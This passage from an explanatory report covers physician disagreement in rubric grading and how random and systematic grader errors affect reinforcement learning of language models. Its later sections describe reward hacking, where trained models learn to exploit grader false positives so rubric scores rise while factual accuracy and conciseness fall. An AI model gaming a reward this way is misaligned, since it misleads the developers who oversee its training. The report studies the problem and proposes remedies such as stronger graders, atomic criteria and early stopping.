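Disagreement varied with the type of uncertainty in the conversation, which other physicians had already classified for 8,526 cases. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% of those with genuine medical ambiguity, and 28.0% of those with missing context or unclear phrasing. Under a second set of labels, graders also disagreed more often when context was insufficient (35.3% compared with 25.8%).

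Adding missing information is therefore a promising way to reduce disagreement, but the comparison does not adjust for which criterion the physicians were grading. Borgohain and Mariathas report that criteria explain 3.9% of the variance in whether graders disagree, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points between criteria. If conversations with missing context also had harder criteria, that could explain part of the 15-point gap. In any case, the uncertainty categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

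The result for medical ambiguity also needs careful reading, because a question can be medically ambiguous even when the verdict on a particular criterion is clear. For example, doctors may be unsure which of two drugs is better and still agree that an answer should mention both.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

A developer with several graders per answer may want to know which to trust. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating each rater's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. The model assumes that every case has one true label and that each rater has fixed error rates, such as a 10% chance of saying "met" when the truth is "not met". It also assumes that raters make their errors independently.

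Documentation from Toloka, a data-labelling company, describes two alternating steps. The first uses the current estimates of each rater's error rates to calculate how probable each label is for each case. The second uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates. The steps can start from majority votes and repeat until the estimates stop changing.

The model gives more weight to a rater who usually agrees with other accurate raters. Suppose half of all cases are "met", rater A is right 90% of the time, and raters B and C are each right 65% of the time. If A says "met" and the other two say "not met", the odds in favour of "met" are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.35 / 0.65)², or 2.6 to 1. The model gives "met" a probability of 72%, even though the majority said "not met".

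This is reasonable when the question is factual, such as whether an answer contains the right emergency number. It fails when two verdicts are defensible. Suppose five physicians grade 100 answers and all agree on 80 of them, half of which meet the criterion. The other 20 answers give a correct warning in general terms. Three physicians want the warning to be specific and say "not met", while two accept it and say "met".

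The model can assign only one true label to each of those 20 answers, and it uses the label given by the three physicians in the majority. It therefore estimates that these three never make mistakes and that the other two wrongly say "met" for 20 of the 60 answers it labels "not met". If three of the five physicians had accepted general warnings, the model would have rated the two stricter physicians as unreliable instead, even though each physician applied a consistent standard. Collecting more answers from the same panel would make the model's estimates more precise without correcting them.

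*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) shows that ambiguous cases can have more or fewer errors than other cases, depending on how an error is defined. Four people judged whether one sentence followed from another for 500 pairs of sentences. When an error meant departing from the consensus, the odds of an error were nine times as high for ambiguous pairs as for the rest. For a typical rater, the error rate was about 35% for ambiguous pairs and 6% for the rest. When an error meant a label that the same person later rejected, the odds were about a third lower for ambiguous pairs, with a rate of about 6% compared with 8% for the rest.

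The ninefold figure is partly circular because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous pairs from the pattern of labels, and when raters are divided, some must depart from the consensus. The second result is less circular. Whether raters rejected their own labels depended strongly on the rater and hardly at all on the sentences, which suggests that people were no less sure of their own labels when they disagreed with others. The study had only four raters, so this may not hold for other groups.

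### Asking raters to explain and reconsider

Chew and colleagues took the later judgments from a form of structured adjudication, in which raters give reasons and then reconsider. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), the four raters wrote an explanation for each label, 1,933 in all. Two months later they judged whether the explanations, including their own, supported the labels, without knowing who had written each one.

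Some items that started with several labels had only one after people judged their own explanations, and many more did after they judged each other's. *VariErr NLI* concludes that apparent differences of opinion often hide errors, although some differences remained.

When people reject their own explanation, that is good evidence of an error. Rejection by someone else is weaker evidence, because that person may hold the opposing view. A developer who deletes every label that peers reject could remove legitimate minority opinions along with the mistakes.

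In the larger biopsy study, a panel of three experts had to agree on a diagnosis for each biopsy. They independently gave the same diagnosis for 180 of the 240 biopsies and settled the other 60 in meetings. In 17 of those 60, the panel's diagnosis differed from the one most participating pathologists had given. The panel may have been right, since its members were leading specialists, but someone who sees only the final diagnosis cannot tell these biopsies from the ones on which everyone agreed.

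Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Schaekermann and colleagues that distinguishes resolvable from irresolvable disagreement among experts analysing medical data. A meeting alone is a poor way to tell which kind a case involves, because physicians who discuss a record tend to converge on a view that another pair would not share. It is better to have raters exchange written reasons and judge the case again alone, and then to check whether a second group reaches the same result.

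### Diagnosing a set of ratings

Suppose six physicians grade six cases twice, three weeks apart and in a different order, and write a short reason for each verdict. This invented table lists the first verdict before the second, with Y for "met" and N for "not met".

| Case and criterion | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gives the emergency number | YY | YY | YY | YY | YY | NN |
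| 2. Warns against driving | NN | NN | NN | NN | NN | NN |
| 3. Explains the risks adequately (first answer) | YY | YY | NN | NN | YY | NN |
| 4. Explains the risks adequately (second answer) | YY | YY | NN | NN | YY | NN |
| 5. Recommends a safe dose | YN | NY | YN | NY | YY | NN |
| 6. Makes the right choice between surgery and waiting | NN | YY | YY | YY | NN | NN |

In the first round, kappa is only 0.09, and cases 3 to 6 are each split three to three. One round of verdicts could not show that these cases have different problems.

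Before looking for noise in the ratings, the developer should check that every rater completed the whole task. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), one rater supplied a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items. Agreement with that rater was about five times as high when the comparison included only those items.

Rater F may need retraining. F never says "met", while the others say it 5 to 9 times out of 12. Since everyone graded the same cases, this is level noise. F also rejects case 1, which everyone else accepts both times. A lone strict grader may have noticed a real error, so the developer should read F's reason before deciding. If F objects that the number came in the second paragraph, and the criterion doesn't mention position, F needs more training and a test on new cases. But F is not the main problem, because leaving out F's verdicts lowers first-round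 disagreement only from 46% to 40% of pairs.

Four of the six physicians change their verdict on case 5, and none changes a verdict on any other case. Their reasons show that they were guessing how well the patient's kidneys worked, which determines whether the dose is safe. The developer should add the kidney test result to the question and have the physicians grade the answer again. If they still change their minds, the dose is probably close to the safe limit, and averaging more ratings will help more than adding detail.

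The criterion needs rewriting in cases 3 and 4, where nobody changes a verdict and the same physicians are on each side both times. A, B and E accept an answer that names the main risks, while C and D want to know how likely those risks are. They disagree about what "adequately" means. The developer has to decide what the answer should contain and put that in the criterion, for example "names the most serious complication and says how often it occurs". New physicians should test this wording, because the original six have already formed a view of what the criterion means.

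Each physician is also consistent about case 6, in which the answer recommends a hip operation for a frail patient, but they disagree with one another. They have the same facts and understand the criterion the same way. B, C and D give more weight to years with less pain, and A and E to the risk of dying in surgery. Each should read the others' reasons and judge again alone. If they still disagree, and a second group does too, the developer should record the share of physicians who say "met" and not force a single verdict.

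Five verdicts are too few to estimate well what share of physicians would say "met". Even if 90% would, there is an 8% chance that three or fewer of the five will. With 20 physicians, the chance that 12 or fewer will say "met" is below 0.1%. Most developers can't afford 20 physicians for every answer, but they can use 20 for the few cases that remain divided after the cheaper checks.

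## Theory and training runs with noisy rewards

An AI model can be trained on rubric grades even if some of them are wrong, because training uses many thousands of grades and random mistakes partly cancel out, as they do when a hospital averages reviews of many deaths. Mistakes that follow a pattern do not cancel out, and the model can learn the pattern.

### How a model learns from grades

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The common method described earlier is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For a group of answers to the same prompt, GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Answers with a positive result become more likely, and those with a negative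 result become less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight answers, two of them correct, and a perfect grader gives correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a normalized score of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If the grader gave all eight answers the same score, every normalized score would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that prompt.

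### Why random errors scale the signal by J

Now suppose the grader accepts 90% of correct answers (its true-positive rate) and 20% of wrong ones (its false-positive rate). Correct answers average 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2. The gap is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect grader, and this gap is J. As Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show, in general

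expected grade = false-positive rate + J × true grade

The first term is the same for every answer, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average, leaving the true difference between answers multiplied by J. The same holds when the score is the share of rubric criteria met. If each verdict is wrong with probability e, the expected score is e + (1 − 2e) × the true score, so J is 1 − 2e.

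The formula assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. It does not hold if the grader is more likely to accept a wrong answer when it is long or contains a particular phrase.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do over a whole training run. Let p be the share of a model's answers to a prompt that are wrong, and σ the standard deviation of the grades. In the simplest version of their model

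rate of change of p = −(learning rate) × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Apart from the minus sign, every factor on the right except J is positive, so the direction of change depends on the sign of J. If J is above zero, wrong answers become steadily rarer. If J is zero, the grades contain no information and the model drifts. If J is below zero, the grader favours wrong answers on average, and more training makes the model worse.

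Rad and colleagues call the first case "rate, not fate", because noise slows learning but doesn't change where the model ends up. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. By their formula, this holds only when about half of the answers are right. With equal error rates and 95% of answers right, learning would run at about a quarter of its speed with a perfect grader. On such an easy prompt, a perfect grader's scores hardly vary, so dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the few differences. A noisy grader's mistakes keep its scores varying, so the division magnifies differences less.

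If two equally accurate graders make independent errors, the formula implies that learning from one of them is √kappa times as fast as learning from a perfect grader, where kappa measures the two graders' agreement on answers to that prompt. In the two cases above, kappa would be 0.25 and about 0.06. Noise therefore slows learning most late in training, when most answers are good and graders agree less about which is better, as in the study of AI-written medical notes.

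The rule that noise changes how fast a model learns but not where it ends up ("rate, not fate") has two exceptions. First, a model that never produces a correct answer won't learn to, because training can only increase the frequency of answers the model already gives. Second, developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model, known as a KL penalty. Training then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a lower J means a lower final accuracy, however long the training lasts.

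### From disagreement to J

J compares a grader with the truth, which is often unknown for medical answers. The rate at which two graders disagree gives a rough substitute. If each is wrong on a share e of verdicts, independently of the other, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

disagreement = 2e(1 − e)

Since J = 1 − 2e, this rearranges to J = √(1 − 2 × disagreement). The physicians who graded HealthBench answers disagreed on about 22% of verdicts, so e is about 12.6% and J about 0.75. Their estimated kappa was 0.38. If the errors are random, grades can therefore keep three quarters of the difference between good and bad answers even when kappa looks poor.

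The estimate also depends on the two error rates being equal. If physicians judged 77% of criteria met, as assumed earlier, a 22% disagreement rate is consistent with a J from 0.52, if all the errors are false positives, to 0.86, if all are false negatives.

Shared mistakes are a bigger problem because they never appear as disagreement. For example, graders who faithfully applied the HealthBench criterion that penalizes good first-aid advice would agree perfectly, but J for that criterion would be negative.

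### Training runs with injected errors

Researchers can test these predictions on programming problems, because running a program against tests gives nearly correct grades. They then add errors to the grades at a known rate. Rad and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems, with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. They repeated each condition five times and measured accuracy on 594 other problems.

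| Grader | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 12.8% |
| J = 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| J = 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| J = 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| J = 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| J = 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| J = −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicted. With a J of 0.7, the model gained 73% as much as it did with perfect grades. But the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, while accuracy was still rising, so it is unclear whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

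The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ because most of this model's answers were wrong, so false positives affected many more answers than false negatives did and added more noise. Rad and colleagues' formula predicts that learning would start about 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives. The actual gain was 1.8 times as large.

The theory does not explain the size of the collapse in the last row, because a J of −0.1 should change the model only slowly. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing model wrote longer answers, which the software cut off and scored as zero. That would have pushed J further below zero.

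Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied how the errors were grouped. They trained models on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, much like a rubric with three criteria, and scored the models by the share of tests they passed on 90 other problems. The model wrote 16 answers per problem. Every condition with errors in this table reversed 10% of the verdicts on average. The figures are the best scores during training.

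| What the error reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Every verdict on all 16 answers together | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's verdicts on all 16 answers | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All three verdicts on one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single verdicts, independently | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Before training, the two models scored 0.487 and 0.609. Independent errors in single verdicts therefore reduced each model's gain from training by about a tenth. Both models lost more when errors differed from answer to answer, but the differences are uncertain because most of these conditions had only one or two runs.

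A likely reason is that training compares each answer with the others in its group. If all 16 answers are correct and the grader reverses every verdict, the scores are still equal and the model learns nothing false. If the grader reverses only a few verdicts, some correct answers score lower than others, and dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies the difference.

Random errors by a rubric grader most closely resemble the last row, and the 12.6% estimated for HealthBench physicians is slightly above the 10% that Plesner and colleagues tested. The claim in their paper's title rests mainly on the milder kind of error, which reverses the whole group's verdicts together. With Qwen3 8B, errors of that kind lowered the score by less than 1 percentage point at rates up to 20%, although the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points. The loss was about 2 points at 30%, and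 the best score fell to 0.817 at 40%.

At 50% noise, the test results contained no information, but the model still improved to 0.599. It could learn from the one part of the reward that Plesner and colleagues had left free of errors, a penalty for answers without a proper code block.

### Differences between models and training setups

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grading errors in reinforcement learning. Some found that random errors did little harm, while others found large losses.

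In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training without reversals. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although that rate gives a J of 0.4, which should only have slowed its learning.

El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty, two conditions under which noise should lower final accuracy. They also left out clipping, a limit on how far one update can move the model. In a short test, restoring it raised the accuracy of a noisy run by about 6 points, so part of the loss came from the setup.

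Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with completely random rewards raised its score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. This seems to contradict the theory altogether, because random rewards have a J of zero and the model should learn nothing from them. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The benchmark may have been in the model's earlier training data, or clipping may have strengthened a useful behavior the model already had. Llama models trained with random rewards gained little or got worse.

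A higher benchmark score is thus weak evidence that the grader was good, especially with Qwen models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used one with more than 32 billion parameters. Little is known about how much random error a larger model from another family would tolerate.

### Errors that a model can exploit

When a scoring error depends on something in the answer, such as its length or format, a model can learn to cause it, which it can't do with a random error. If the error raises the score, training reinforces it. Developers call this reward hacking.

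Egashira and colleagues, whose experiments Gupta and Joshi describe, built arithmetic graders that wrongly accepted any answer with a certain feature. With one such feature, the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. With another, it stalled at 64.3%. When the feature caused the error only half the time, the model did not exploit it. The damage depended on how often the model produced the feature at the start and how much it gained by doing so.

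A grader can thus make few errors at first and still ruin a training run, because optimization pushes the model toward answers that the grader wrongly accepts. As the model changes, the false-positive rate rises and J falls, so measuring J before training will not reveal the problem.

Systematic errors that the model cannot trigger do less damage. Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers typical of the model. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. The model's answers did not affect which questions had a wrong reference, so it had no shortcut to learn.

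Plesner and colleagues also replaced the program tests with AI models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller grader, the score later fell to 0.652 while the scores the grader gave kept rising. Both graders recognised more than 90% of the passed tests, but the smaller one wrongly predicted a pass for more of the failed tests. Plesner and colleagues did only one training run with each grader and did not identify a particular exploit, but a widening gap between the grader's scores and the true ones is the usual sign of reward hacking.

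### A weak and a strong rubric grader

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on rubrics. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. One set of runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and the other a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more advanced models from different developers judged the same answers by the same criteria, but its verdicts were not used in training.

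Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical verdicts and the strong one on 92.1%. The weak grader's errors were 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. These figures and the 82.9% add up to 100%, so they are shares of all verdicts. Calculating J requires separate error rates for the criteria the panel judged unmet and those it judged met, which can be worked out only if the share judged met is known. For any share between 20% and 70%, J would be above 0.5, and if the errors were random, the weak grader should only have slowed learning.

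To see what the model was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the training grader newly credited. They calculated the share of these criteria, weighted by points, that all three panel models rejected.

| Subject | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15 to 21% |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19 to 28% |

There was no upward trend under the strong grader. In medicine, the weak grader produced the same pattern with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so using a larger model did not avoid the problem.

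A rising share alone does not prove exploitation, because random errors also produce some new credits between checks, and these make up a larger part of the total once real progress slows. But random errors at fixed rates can't explain the scores. If errors were random at fixed rates, the grader's average would equal a constant plus J times the true score, so the two would rise and fall together. In the medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the weak grader's score kept rising.

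The model trained with the weak grader declined similarly on HealthBench, which was not used in training. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost 25% of the gain, but these scores give a loss of about 20%. The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

Agreement with human experts would have given little warning of the weak grader's later errors. On a separate set of medical answers, the weak grader matched experts' verdicts almost as well as the strong one, with a macro-F1 of 0.763 compared with 0.802, or kappas of roughly 0.53 and 0.60. The answers came from models that had not been trained against these graders, so they included few of the kind that the weak grader would later misjudge.

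In the same comparison, the panel's unanimous verdict had a macro-F1 of 0.805 with the experts, hardly better than the strong grader, so some of the 15 to 21% that the panel rejected may have deserved credit. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only once in each condition, so they cannot tell how much the results would vary between runs.

The graders failed in three main ways. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion (36% of the 53,447 wrongly credited cases), credited something that the answer merely implied (35%), or accepted a related point in place of the required one (29%). The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The physicians who graded *ClinConsensus* also disagreed over implied content.

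### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the three panel models to compare answers from before and after training. With the rubric, on 85.8% of prompts they chose the answer from the model trained with the strong medical grader. Without the rubric, they chose the untrained model's answer on 78.4% of prompts. They also rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

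| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, while only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of reward criteria that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of penalty criteria they satisfied fell slightly. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The extra length helps answers meet criteria but also leaves more room for false claims that no criterion covers.

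Checklists in hospital review have the same weakness, but it is worse in model training because training changes a model in whatever way raises its score, while doctors mostly don't write their notes to satisfy an auditor.

However, the judges without a rubric had instructions that favored short, accurate answers. They were to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Different instructions might have produced a smaller preference for the untrained model. No physicians compared the answers, so it is unclear how many would have shared the models' preference. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste, and it appeared in all three models' judgments.

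The judges' preference for the untrained model was also weaker on HealthBench prompts. Excluding ties, they preferred it on 57% of these prompts, compared with 82% of prompts from the collection used for training. Overall quality fell by only 0.24 points on the HealthBench prompts. Training on rubrics may therefore do less harm on some kinds of question than on others.

The stronger grader reduced the loss of quality but did not eliminate it. One judge's scores for overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

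### Which remedy addresses which problem

| Problem | Effect on training | What can help | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random disagreement | Slower learning, sometimes lower final accuracy | Averaging independent graders, clearer criteria, longer training | Penalties for unwanted content |
| Errors the model can exploit | Scores rise while quality stalls or falls | Stronger graders, atomic criteria, stopping early | Averaging graders with the same weakness |
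| Criteria that omit what matters | Answers improve only on what the rubric lists | Revised rubrics | Stronger graders, averaging |

Averaging several graders' verdicts helps training less than it helps a decision about one case. If three graders each err independently on 12.6% of verdicts, their majority errs on about 4.4%, and J rises from 0.75 to 0.91. The signal is about a fifth stronger for three times as much grading. Random errors also cancel across prompts, so a developer with plenty of prompts might do better to have one grader score three times as many answers, which isn't an option for a hospital judging a single death.

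AI graders gain even less from averaging, because they share mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the votes of nine leading models carried only about as much information as two independent votes. That is close to the limit of 2.2 independent votes estimated earlier from two graders of Japanese answers. Gupta and Joshi found no study that had tested such combinations of graders in training.

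If the error rates are known, the developer can instead correct for them. Cai and colleagues' simplest correction subtracts the false-positive rate from each grade and divides by J, which makes the average grade correct. In GRPO, this correction has to replace the usual standardisation, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel it. It also makes each grade noisier when J is small. Their other correction needs only the false-negative rate. Gupta and Joshi report that it failed when the references contained mistakes typical of the model, even with the true error rates. They also report that nobody has tested either correction against errors a model can exploit.

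A stronger grader is the best-supported defense against exploitable errors, but each fix tends to cover only known weaknesses. In one study from the survey, researchers retrained graders on inputs that had fooled them. This prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives, but a new search found inputs that fooled the retrained graders 9 to 31% of the time. Egashira and colleagues tried switching regularly to a correct grader. Using it at every tenth step delayed training that would otherwise have stalled, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step, which would leave a developer with little need for the flawed grader.

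Atomic criteria, which each ask for one thing, should remove many of the errors in which a grader gives credit for a compound criterion when the answer meets only part of it. A criterion can also say that the answer must state the point explicitly, so that graders don't credit content that is only implied. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train with rewritten criteria, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Stricter wording could also penalise answers that a sensible reader would understand.

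Stopping training early limits the damage once exploitation has begun. To decide when to stop, the developer needs a signal other than the training score, which in these runs was highest at or near the end. An independent panel can provide one, but this requires three more verdicts for every criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that takes less work to obtain. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score.

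Neither signal detects a missing criterion. With the strong grader, both were highest near the end of training, so a developer following them would have kept training even as judges without the rubric increasingly preferred the untrained model.

Omissions have to be fixed in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving more weight to penalties, adding criteria against specific faults and updating the rubric during training, but have not yet tested these changes. In one comparison described in the survey, a model trained with rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0 on HealthBench, against 35.9 for a model trained with rubrics written with one. A developer can find out what a rubric leaves out by having physicians who haven't seen the rubric compare answers from before and after training. The developer can then draft the missing criteria from the physicians' reasons for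 preferring the older answers.
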